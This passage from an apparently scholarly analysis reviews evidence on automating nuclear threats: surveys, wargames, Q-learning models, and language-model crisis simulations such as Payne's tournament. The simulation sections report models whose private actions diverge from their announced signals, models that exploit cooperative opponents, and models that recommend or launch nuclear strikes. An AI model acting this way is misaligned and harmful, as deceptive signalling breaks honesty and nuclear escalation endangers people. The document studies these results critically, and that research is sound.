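The nine-point difference could also be partly luck. If every MP answered, it amounts to only about ten people. Schwartz and Horowitz report a *p*-value of about 0.02, meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 2 percent of the time if automation had no effect. That is fairly good evidence for a single question, but they tested three outcomes on the same MPs and only this one was significant.

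The size of the effect of automation also depends on how the researchers count the answers. On the seven-point scale MPs used, making the vague warning an explicit nuclear threat increased their opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points, and automating the threat added another 0.18. If the answers are reduced to whether an MP supported crossing the line, support fell by 13 percentage points, and automation accounts for about 9 of them. Automation may have mattered mainly to MPs who were close to the middle of the scale.

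Reading both versions may have helped MPs guess what the researchers were looking for. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that found little sign of participants adjusting their answers to fit such guesses. The MPs' answers also suggest they did not do this, since anyone trying to please the researchers would presumably have rated the automated threat as more believable too.

MPs' estimates of accidental use make their reluctance harder to explain as a calculation. They thought crossing the line would raise the chance of nuclear use from about 26 to 39 percent under the human threat and from about 28 to 39 percent under the automated one, so the automated threat gave them slightly less reason to stay out.

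These estimates may explain why many MPs were willing to cross the line at all. In the Chicken model, a state should yield if the chance of war from standing firm exceeds 18 percent, but this assumes that yielding is safe. If yielding still carries a 26 percent chance of war, the threshold rises to about 40 percent, which is just above the MPs' estimate. (This treats any nuclear use as the model's war and uses its invented payoffs, so it shouldn't be taken as a measurement of what MPs want.)

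### How much the scenario assumes

The scenario's most favorable assumption for automation is that intelligence agencies confirm the system is on. A real government would have to infer this from imperfect evidence, a problem covered earlier in the models of observation. If respondents thought there was only an even chance that the system was on, the effect on belief should be about half as large, or roughly 6 points instead of 12.3.

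In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article for War on the Rocks, Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that states would be tempted to bluff and would be unlikely to share their source code. They think a claim of automation would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or didn't trust his officers. They argue that their results suggest even a moderate chance that the system is real might make a rival consider backing down. That is plausible, but the experiments provide little evidence for it because they didn't vary how sure participants could be that the system was real.

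The two versions of the threat also differ in more than who decides. The automated version includes a second public announcement, identifies the sensors that would trigger a launch, and mentions artificial intelligence. Each of these could make a threat more believable or more frightening. A stricter comparison would have Putin announce equally detailed standing orders to a named general. If that had the same effect, the advantage would come from delegating the decision or describing it in detail, rather than from using a machine.

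Estonia is also hard to classify as an easy or a difficult case for automation. Britain has nuclear weapons and a treaty obligation to help, and Russia has made nuclear threats before without carrying them out, which should make people less willing to back down. But Russia has also accepted enormous losses in Ukraine and once built Perimeter. Schwartz and Horowitz consider the test fair on balance. They also note that the threat could count as deterrence, because it aims to prevent a NATO attack, or as compellence, because it aims to make NATO abandon an existing promise.

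Nobody in these studies had to make a decision in a crisis. MPs are closer to power than most survey participants, but few would take part in such a decision, and a misjudgment on a questionnaire can't lead to nuclear war. A prime minister would have advisers, allies and secret intelligence, and might have several days to look for a way around the machine. In the first study, Schwartz and Horowitz asked about military help for Estonia that didn't involve missiles or strike aircraft, and found that explicit nuclear threats reduced support even for that, compared with the vaguer warning. They don't report asking about an attack on the launch system itself.

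Only Russia automates in the scenario, so the experiments are evidence about the one-sided models and can't show whether mutual automation is a prisoner's dilemma. Testing that would require at least two more versions, one in which only NATO automates its response and one in which both sides do.

### From nuclear to conventional threats

Schwartz and Horowitz leave conventional threats to future research. Automation may have a smaller effect on these threats, because removing the human matters most when carrying out the threat could be suicidal. Sterbenz and Trager argue that a threat to send drones against a weak state is already fairly believable because the state making it would lose little by carrying it out.

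Most surveys about autonomous weapons measure whether the public approves of using them. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, for example, reports a cross-national experiment on this question and warns that earlier experiments mostly surveyed Americans and often described terrorist targets, which may have inflated approval. Public disapproval could make a government reluctant to build such weapons, but it reveals little about whether a rival would believe a threat to use them.

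Schwartz and Horowitz found that automating nuclear launch might help a state coerce others, but their War on the Rocks article calls the changes they found "meaningful but modest" and advises NATO countries against automating because of the risks of malfunction, hacking and escalation. They suggest that states threaten sanctions against anyone who develops such a system, and negotiate a ban even though compliance might be impossible to verify. They also recommend forces that can survive a first strike, which would reduce a state's need to automate for its own defense, though a government that wanted the system for making threats would still have a reason to build it.

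### Would a human question the machine?

The softer wording in the second and third studies left open whether someone could still stop the launch. An override protects against mistakes only if the person using it is willing to disagree with the machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this willingness in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger with some university education.

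Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. The recommendation might be wrong. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the recommendation against a guide.

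In rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer because of that advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These percentages understate how often people follow wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the advice was correct. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

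Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. These figures are poor evidence that cadets would overrule a correct machine, because the study counted people as following advice only if they changed their answer. The number of rounds suggests that the total includes people who were already right and had no reason to change.

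The cadets may have performed better because of their military training, as the researchers suggest, but other explanations are possible. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at recognizing aircraft, getting 77 percent right in practice, while the public got 52 percent, little better than guessing. The statistical adjustment for skill helps, but it can't fully make up for comparing such different groups.

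Missile warning is also a harder setting for a human override. The cadets resisted about nine in ten pieces of bad advice, close to the rate that made an override worthwhile in the earlier model of errors, but they could see the aircraft. An officer watching a missile warning may have nothing comparable to check. The experiment also didn't test whether people notice a danger when the machine gives no warning.

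People can also make things worse by overruling a correct machine. The American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 even though, according to Kahn and colleagues, its combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. The crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

In the Estonia scenario, NATO might really have crossed the line. The computer's warning would then be correct, and an officer who used an override to stop the launch would be refusing to carry out the threat rather than correcting a mistake. Recognizing aircraft doesn't test whether officers would refuse. Training them to catch a machine's mistakes would make accidental war less likely without necessarily weakening the threat, as long as they still obeyed when the warning was real.

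### What senior officers trust

Officers' views of a system may influence whether a military adopts it and how much control humans keep. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He asked them to imagine the US Army using a new AI technology in a large war against an opponent of similar strength. Each officer rated nine versions of this scenario, which randomly varied features such as the technology's purpose, its precision and the number of civilians killed.

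On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' average trust was 0.59 when the system was fully autonomous and 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control. Officers also trusted a manually operated system less than one with shared control, so more human involvement did not always increase trust. Full autonomy reduced trust further when the system carried out strikes. One officer wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision."

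The differences are moderate, and even the fully autonomous system scored above the middle of the scale. Civilian deaths affected trust more, and it fell to 0.47 when they were highest. Lushenko acknowledges that the survey didn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. It also described the battlefield use of a technology, although the study is about high-level decisions. He suggests that future surveys ask about deterrence directly.

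If American officers insist on sharing control, a rival might doubt an American threat to automate completely. But the Estonia experiments concern a Russian threat, and Russian officers may have different views or less influence over the decision.

Lushenko also varied which other country, such as China or Russia, had adopted the technology. He had expected officers to trust AI more if an adversary was using it, but found no clear difference. Some officers said an adversary's use made them less confident, because a country that had the technology might also know how to defeat it. This is weak evidence against the idea that a rival's automation makes one's own look safer, but the models of mutual automation don't depend on trust. A government that distrusted its machine could still switch it on if it expected to lose without one.

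## Wargames in which people set the machines' autonomy

Unlike survey respondents who say they oppose crossing a red line, players in a wargame have to deal with what happens after they choose. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs the wargaming program at Stanford's Hoover Institution, and two coauthors define a wargame by its human players, rules, consequences and immersive scenario. In a few such games, players have decided how much autonomy to give their own weapons.

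### Autonomy as a signal in the RAND game

The RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Wong and eight colleagues, draws on a wargame in which players could put their weapons on different autonomous settings. In Wong's scenario, which she discussed in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), China has become dominant and the United States, Japan and South Korea are trying to balance its power. Players used the settings during the conflict to signal resolve and commitment.

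This is the closest anyone has come to observing people use delegation to machines as a commitment. It suggests that the idea occurs to people in a simulated crisis as well as to game theorists. But the finding covers only what players meant to convey, not whether their opponents understood the message or gave way because of it.

A team that gives its ships full autonomy can usually take it back, unlike a driver in Chicken who has thrown the steering wheel out of the window. The setting makes war more likely while it lasts, much like the military alerts that Schelling described. With the Chicken payoffs used earlier, a rival should yield once the chance of war from standing firm exceeds about 18 percent. If more autonomy raised that chance from 10 to 25 percent, the rival should yield, provided it noticed the change and expected it to last.

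In the same game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended, which showed the danger of this tactic. That supports the assumption, in the earlier model of mutual automation, that machines bring their own risk of war. But one game gives little information about the size of that risk, because an event that happens in the only game played is compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a probability as low as 5 percent. There was also no matching game without autonomous weapons, so human commanders might have escalated too.

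RAND also concluded that manned systems may deter better than unmanned ones, but that replacing manned systems with unmanned ones may not look like a weaker security commitment. These can both be true if an attacker worries more about killing sailors than about sinking a drone, while an ally cares mainly that the United States still sends something that can fight.

The first lesson is consistent with Sterbenz and Trager, who expect soldiers in danger to remain a strong signal. But the tripwire surveys found that the deaths of a small force increase public support for war only modestly. Players who believe in tripwires will treat an attack on a crewed ship as more serious, and the game's results will reflect that belief whether or not it is correct.

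### The CSIS games

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried to turn a wargame into an experiment. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two tabletop exercises from early 2023 with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players acted as Green, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange, has a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple.

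The organizers randomly assigned players to two groups. One group received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, which were about equal to Green's. The other group learned that Purple had AI, but not how much it had or how Purple used it. Everything else was the same, including Purple's moves, which the organizers had secretly scripted so that Purple escalated in every round.

In the first round, a diplomatic and military crisis, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24, which offered six levels of severity each for diplomacy, information, military action and economic pressure. In the second round, Purple fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange and killed four of Green's military advisers. In the third, Purple struck Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and air bases, and threatened to use nuclear weapons. After each attack, players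 chose a military response and which part of Purple's command and weapons network to hit.

| | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First-round responses** | 10 at the mildest level, 14 at level three | 4 at the mildest level, 23 at level three | No, for overall severity |
| **Preferred targets** | Data processing and decision systems | Weapons | No |
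| **Perceived risk of nuclear escalation** | Similar | Similar | No |
| **Response to the third-round attack** | Limited strikes | Stronger strikes, still without nuclear weapons | Yes |

Players who knew about Purple's AI expected it to notice mild signals, so they used more of them. Players who didn't know about it tended to probe with stronger moves, and by the third round some argued for "escalating to de-escalate", hoping that a hard conventional blow would make up for what they didn't know.

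This complicates the earlier result that a commitment has no effect on a rival who doesn't know about it. The CSIS players knew that Purple had AI but were uncertain about its role, and this seems to have made them more aggressive. A state that advertises its automation but hides the details might therefore provoke a stronger attack instead of a retreat. But Purple's AI was a general military capability, and nobody told the players that it would retaliate automatically.

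The third-round result is also less certain than it looks because it was the only significant difference among six reported comparisons. If automation had no effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference would still be about 26 percent. Players also discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers.

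The results that were not significant are just as hard to interpret, because each group had only 14 or 15 people. If a quarter of one group and three-quarters of the other would choose a harsh response, a standard test would detect even that large a difference only about four times in five. CSIS nevertheless concludes that AI is as likely to stabilize a crisis as to destabilize it. The games can't support that conclusion, because both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games tested the effect of knowing about the rival's AI. CSIS recommends adding a version in which the rival has none.

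### Where the two studies disagree

CSIS complains that earlier claims about AI and escalation rest on literature reviews, imagined scenarios and "illustrative wargames". That fairly describes the evidence from RAND's single game. But the CSIS games can't refute RAND's finding about speed, because no machine on either side could react before its owners had decided what to do. Purple followed a script, and Green's players had time to discuss each move.

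The studies disagree more directly about whether leaders would hand over control. CSIS argues that no senior leader is likely to let an algorithm make every decision in a crisis. RAND's players gave their weapons only some autonomy, apparently for good strategic reasons, but the weapons' speed still made the crisis worse.

RAND thinks machines will probably be worse than people at understanding deterrence signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. CSIS's players were more confident that Purple's AI would detect a mild signal, but some worried about how it would interpret one. They wanted more surveillance of Purple's forces but recognized that Purple's warning software might mistake this for preparation to attack.

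CSIS offers some reassurance on this point, arguing that software trained on past data should usually treat more surveillance as routine because wars are rare and surveillance is common. The rarity of attacks is also why most attack warnings are false. But a government that mainly feared missing an attack could adjust the software to react anyway, and a system that always predicted peace would be useless for warning.

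### Hoover's players keep a human in the loop

Players in a later game had a clear choice about whether to use automation and decided against it. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes taking part in a Hoover Institution game in fall 2025. He and other players, a mix of political staffers and China specialists, advised China's president during a standoff with the United States over Taiwan. A naval commander asked permission to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defenses of every Chinese ship in the area and fire at threats.

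The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Keating's group turned it on and required a human order before it could fire. It malfunctioned anyway and killed American personnel, which brought the two countries close to war. According to Keating, every group kept a human in the loop no matter how dangerous the crisis became.

Keating wrote as a participant, but an earlier game in the series has a published design. In that game, the Hoover Institution (2023) briefed players on a 2026 crisis in which China rehearses what looks like an invasion of Taiwan and the United States sends an aircraft carrier group. The American players could recommend letting a new AI weapon fire automatically or using it only to find targets. The researchers varied what they told players about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. Whatever the players recommended,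 they then learned that the president had chosen automatic fire and that a misfire had caused Chinese casualties.

Scripting an accident is a sensible way to study how people respond to one, since every group has to face it. It can't show whether a human veto prevents accidents, because the designers decided in advance that one would happen. The malfunction in Keating's game was also scripted, so it isn't evidence that keeping a human in the loop is useless.

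The refusal to automate is more informative, and it differs from what RAND observed. One explanation is that Hoover's players were thinking about protecting ships, while RAND's were also trying to impress an opponent. The system's accuracy may also explain the refusal. A system that is right 95 percent of the time would have a 64 percent chance of making at least one mistake if it had to identify 20 ships and aircraft and its errors were independent. Insisting on a human order was reasonable in waters as crowded as those in the game.

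The players may also have disliked giving up control. If so, their behavior supports Reiter's argument that states prefer to preserve their freedom of action, though staffers' choices in a wargame are weak evidence about the Chinese leadership.

### Games about rules and equipment

Other wargames have been about how to restrain autonomous systems. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on an exercise about uncrewed and AI-controlled vessels in the South China Sea, organized by Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at the Center for a New American Security. Existing international agreements fit these vessels badly because some call for precautions such as a constant lookout, which a ship without a crew can't post, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. The experts in the exercise favored safety protocols that a country could adopt on its own.

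Such protocols don't require a rival's consent, which makes them easier to adopt than a treaty, but they do nothing to prevent accidents by the rival's machines.

In some games the designers, instead of the players, decide how autonomous the equipment is. For *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues modified a commercial board game to compare remotely operated combat vehicles with fully autonomous ones in battles between American and Russian companies. Garlauskas's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) reports a game about long-range submarine drones in a war over Taiwan. In the game, the drones were useful for surveillance and for attacks in narrow sea passages but vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. Such games can help estimate what automation adds in battle, but they don't test whether choosing more of it makes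 a rival back down.

### Moves that the models leave out

Schelling, who took part in crisis games, pointed out that nobody can make a list of the things that would never occur to him. A wargame brings in other people who will think of some of them. CSIS's players asked third parties to mediate, moved ships and aircraft away from Purple, and looked for ways to confuse the software that advised its leaders.

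Some of these ideas could backfire. Players who knew about Purple's AI considered attacking its decision systems to give humans more time to respond. That could help if the software is rushing leaders into decisions, but cutting off the high command in a system like the Soviet Perimeter could help transfer launch authority to someone in a bunker. CSIS therefore warns that attacks on a rival's network could set off a "dead hand". A model would include this danger only if its author had thought of it.

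Players may also miss a signal entirely. In a 2014 Long Term Strategy Group simulation of amphibious warfare in East Asia, the Chinese team sent ballistic missile submarines into the Bohai Sea to signal resolve to the United States, but the American team never received intelligence about them. In the earlier models, a missed signal like this would have had no effect, but a modeler would have had to choose the probability of missing it.

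The simulation also depended on someone's ruling about what intelligence to give the Americans. That ruling determined whether they learned of the submarines, and a different one could have led to a different crisis. This problem is worse for imaginary machines, because nobody at the table can observe what they would do. If the umpires think that autonomous weapons are quick to shoot, the game will probably escalate, and players will learn mainly what the umpires believe.

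### What it would take to measure the effect

A September 2026 article in War on the Rocks argued for more "analytic" wargames, which control variables, test specific hypotheses and repeat the game often enough for statistical analysis. An analytic game about automated threats would need live teams on both sides. Researchers could randomly decide whether a team may automate its response and whether its rival can see if it has. They could also fix the machine's error rate beforehand and roll dice to decide when it fails, so that the result would not depend on an umpire's opinion of AI.

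Testing whether rivals back down more often against automated weapons would require many more games than anyone has reported. Suppose that rivals back down in 20 percent of games against human-controlled weapons and 40 percent against automated ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind, or 160 in total. If each side had five players and nobody played twice, they would need 1,600 people. This is one reason researchers have begun giving similar crises to language models, which can play thousands of games but may not behave like the officials they replace.

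## Computer experiments with learning agents and language models

Most machines in the earlier models follow fixed rules, so a rival's actions in one crisis don't change how they respond in the next. A delegate that keeps learning adjusts its behavior based on its results, which depend partly on what the rival does. The rival may therefore be able to train the delegate to give way.

### Teaching a machine to yield

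Q-learning is one of the simplest ways for a program to learn from rewards. The program stores an estimate of how well each action pays, called a Q-value, and usually picks the action with the highest one. After each result, it updates the value of the action it took:

new value = old value + α × (reward + γ × best value available next − old value)

The learning rate, α, controls how far one result moves the estimate, and γ controls how much later rewards count. Suppose a program plays Chicken repeatedly with the usual payoffs. Its learning rate is 0.1, and its γ is 0, so it ignores later rewards. Its estimates for both actions start at 0, and it happens to stand firm first.

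- The rival yields, so the reward is 1. The value of standing firm becomes 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.1.
- The program stands firm again, but so does the rival, and the reward is −10. The value of standing firm becomes 0.1 + 0.1 × (−10 − 0.1) = −0.91.

The value of yielding is still 0, so the program yields next time. If the rival keeps standing firm, each retreat lowers the value of yielding, which falls below −0.91 after 23 retreats. The program then stands firm once more, and a second clash lowers the value of standing firm to about −1.8. The value of yielding cannot fall below −1, so from then on the program always yields to this rival, unless it sometimes experiments.

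Even a program with a long record of victories would switch to yielding after one clash. The value of standing firm can never exceed 1, and one clash reduces 1 to −0.1, below the 0 for yielding. A program with a perfect record would keep standing firm after a clash only if its learning rate were below 1/11.

A learner may therefore commit its owner less firmly than a fixed rule does. The rival can do no better than yield to a rule that always stands firm, losing 1 in every crisis. With this learner, it can instead accept a clash, losing 10, and then gain 1 each time the learner retreats. After one clash and five retreats, the rival is better off than if it had yielded every time.

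The owner can prevent this by switching off learning before the system goes into service, but the rival has to know it is off. A rival that believes the machine can still learn may start a clash to influence what it learns.

### Owners who mislead their own agents

The owner could also give the program false rewards, much as Fershtman and Judd's owners paid managers for sales. If the program counts each retreat as a loss of 20 instead of 1, it goes back to standing firm after a single retreat, and it eventually stops yielding altogether against a rival that never yields.

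Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan studied this kind of deception in *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (2022). In their model, learning agents play a repeated game for users, whose only choice is what to tell their agents about their goals. They found that users generally have an incentive to misstate those goals. In related work on auctions, Kolumbus and Nisan found the same incentive when the winner pays the second-highest bid, although a person bidding for himself could do no better than bid what the item is worth to him. When the winner pays his own bid, users do best to tell their agents the truth.

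Some learning agents try to minimize regret, which is the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by using the best single action throughout. A "no-regret" learner is one whose average regret shrinks toward zero over time. This guarantee appeals to an owner, but it also helps an opponent. Deng, Schneider and Sivan showed in *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners* (2019) that an opponent can earn about as much against such a learner as by publicly committing to a strategy first. If the opponent in Chicken always stands firm, the learner's best single action is to yield, so a no-regret learner must end up yielding nearly every time.

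An owner can protect such a learner by giving it misstated goals, but only if the other owner does not do the same. If both owners tell their agents that retreating loses 20, standing firm becomes each agent's best action whatever the other does. The agents are then in a prisoner's dilemma and will learn to stand firm, but their owners are still in a game of Chicken and lose 10 each time.

### From prices to crises

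The best-known evidence that learning agents can punish each other comes from pricing. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learning programs set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level, although they couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs had learned to carry out a threat that nobody had programmed, but learning it took hundreds of thousands of rounds.

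Language models, which produce text and can choose actions described in words, need less practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) that pricing agents built on GPT-4, a 2023 model, also reached high prices, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high those prices were.

Later models have also differed in how they cooperate and punish. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study that the political scientist Kenneth Payne conducted with Baptiste Alloui-Cros, which collected nearly 32,000 decisions by language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini took advantage of cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when hostile opponents made this disastrous.

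The pricing results may not transfer to nuclear crises, because Q-learning depends on being able to try again after a mistake, as a firm can the day after it sets a bad price. Two programs that began by choosing at random in Chicken would go to war in one crisis out of four, and they would get through ten crises without a war only about 6 percent of the time. If war ends the game, the program has no later crisis in which to use what it learned from the fall to −0.91.

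Learning only from the crises one survives is also misleading. A program still in operation has never experienced a war, so it has received a reward of 1 every time it stood firm. Its estimate of the value of standing firm can only rise, even if it has just been lucky. A military could avoid this by training the program in simulations, where it can lose any number of wars, but the program would then learn how to deal with the simulated rival rather than the real one.

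The rival also loses its best way to teach a learning system if a clash would destroy both sides. It could still use smaller confrontations, such as collisions between patrol boats, to teach the system that standing firm leads to losses. The training problem is therefore most serious for systems that handle frequent minor incidents.

### Payne's nuclear-crisis tournament

The language models in crisis experiments have usually finished training before the game begins. They adapt during a game because each new prompt includes a record of earlier turns, but they don't retain what they learned in the next game unless the researchers include that record in its prompts too.

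Payne had three such models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns, and twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's cities. Both sides acted at the same time, and the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory. A large enough lead ended the game.

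| | Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Gemini 3 Flash preview (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins in open-ended games** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| **Wins in deadline games** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **Action matched the signal** | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| **Action was more forceful** | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| **Action was less forceful** | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |

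The wins exclude the games that models played against themselves.

Claude did what it had announced 84 percent of the time at the lower levels of escalation, but at the middle levels it went further than announced 70 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent overall, but this hurt it in open-ended games. It consistently announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents learned that they could escalate safely.

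In games with deadlines, opponents that had learned this were in danger. In one 12-turn standoff, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on a nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won the game. The Q-learner above makes a similar mistake when it relies on past rewards. GPT-5.2, however, may not have planned to mislead anyone.

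### Did credibility speed up escalation?

Payne reports that high credibility on both sides accelerated conflict instead of deterring it. This would challenge the usual view that two states with believable threats will leave each other alone. His evidence is the three games in which a model played itself:

| | Credibility on both sides | First nuclear move | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude against Claude** | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
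| **GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2** | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| **Gemini against Gemini** | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

These games do not support a general claim. The pair with low credibility made a nuclear move soonest, and one of the two pairs with high credibility played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. In other words, neither side in that pair did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. The games also used different scenarios, so the type of crisis may explain some of the difference. At most, the Claude game shows that two players who believe each other's threats can still escalate quickly, much as two drivers in Chicken still crash if both commit to driving straight.

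### How the rules and prompts affect the results

The figure that attracted the most attention, that 95 percent of the games involved the use of tactical nuclear weapons, may include games in which a model threatened to attack cities but used no nuclear weapons. Payne gave each action a score and seems to have counted every action scored at 450 or more as nuclear use, including two threats to attack cities, scored at 850 and 950. Claude reached exactly 850 in 10 of its 14 appearances and never went higher.

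The rules also rewarded escalation. In Chicken, each side loses 10 in a war no matter who started it. In Payne's game, fighting destroyed forces on both sides, but the more forceful side could still gain territory and win. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war on the same turn. Threatening cities gained a state much less territory if nobody had yet used a nuclear weapon, so a state had a reason to use one before making the threat. The models didn't see the scores, but they could see how much territory they had gained or lost.

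Threats were bound to work poorly under these rules, because a model that chose a milder action than its opponent usually lost territory. Several scenarios also included warnings that backing down would lead to disaster, and in one the leaders were told that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". Opponents reduced their level of escalation after 77 of 285 conditional threats, or 27 percent, and no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

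Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effects of time pressure from those of the scenarios the deadlines were part of. GPT-5.2 won 0 of 4 games without a deadline and 6 of 8 with one, which is a large change, but in the deadline games it was also told that its regime would fall or that the loser would get nothing.

The simulation also caused some of the worst outcomes by introducing accidents. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of making it more severe, and only that side knew the change was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games. Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes* describes them as cases in which the models exceeded what their own reasoning called for, but the simulation imposed them. Both times GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less severe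 action that an accident then escalated. Gemini chose all-out war once.

Payne notes that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings. The paper had also not been peer reviewed, according to Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows*.

### Older and newer models

An earlier study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), found much less nuclear use. It simulated eight countries over 14 turns, starting from a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All eight countries in a simulation used the same model and chose from 27 actions. The models were the June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the 2023 models Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 Chat, and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

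All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict. They tended to start arms races but rarely used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues cautioned that their prompts probably affected the results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites a 2025 study with similar results for 12 later models, including Claude 3.5 and o1 (both 2024) and o3-mini (early 2025).

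These studies don't show whether language models became more willing to use nuclear weapons between 2023 and 2025, because their games differed. Payne's game had two hostile powers competing for the same territory, while the countries in the 2024 study could also trade or negotiate with several others. Testing whether the models had changed would require running old and new ones through the same game.

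No known study has rerun Payne's tournament on newer models, but other experiments have tested some of them on individual decisions. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models what a government should do in 76 crisis scenarios, with versions for different countries. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026). Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons, and most of these recommended threats.

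In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had nine models advise a country with nuclear weapons whose opponent has none. It is the last round, the country's leaders expect to win, and a nuclear strike guarantees victory with no possibility of retaliation. GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93 percent of runs in every version of the scenario, even when its side was already certain to win.

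GPT-5.2 lost Payne's open-ended games through restraint, chose nuclear options in at most 23 percent of its answers to Jensen and colleagues, and launched almost every time for Touchent. Its choices depended on what the rules rewarded and how the researchers described the situation, so these results don't show a single underlying willingness to use nuclear weapons.

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, launched in 40 percent of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. Touchent then added an instruction to the English prompt telling the model which language to reason in. The model launched in 93 percent of runs when told to use English, up from 40 percent without the instruction, and in 37 percent when told to use Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs regardless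 of the language.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, subtitled "We Don't Know," League and Dawson (2026) ran another wargame in which AI players led two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. Given the experiments above, a follow-up could vary the scoring, the wording and the model separately, with enough repetitions to measure the effect of each.

### Deploying a model as a commitment

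Jacobs quotes James Johnson, the critic of AI-enabled brinkmanship discussed earlier, as saying that AI may strengthen deterrence by making threats appear more credible. Payne's tournament can't test this claim because his models played the leaders, so nobody in the game handed a decision to a machine to influence a rival. A model could announce that it would fight and still do something else on the same turn. None of the 30 actions let it give up its later choices.

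A government that deploys a model makes that decision before the crisis, and its rival has to know about the deployment and predict what the model will do. An experiment on this would let one player choose among keeping control, installing a fixed rule and handing the decision to a model. It would randomly vary whether the other player learns of the choice. The other player should be a person if the aim is to learn how governments would respond.

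Choosing a model would resemble choosing a manager with particular goals. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) compared three models in 90 simulated conflicts. Llama 3.1 (2024) chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, while Gemini 2.5 (2025) chose 0.90. A government could pick the more aggressive model to frighten its rival, but it would also have to accept that model's other behavior.

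If the model were commercially available, the rival could buy access and test it in thousands of invented crises, which it could not do with a secret launch program. The tests might still mislead it. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time. In the Chicken model, a rival should yield if the chance of war is above about 18 percent, so a rival that relied on those games would stand firm. In the games with deadlines, GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold every time. (This comparison is only an illustration, since crossing Payne's threshold isn't the same as starting the war in the Chicken model.)

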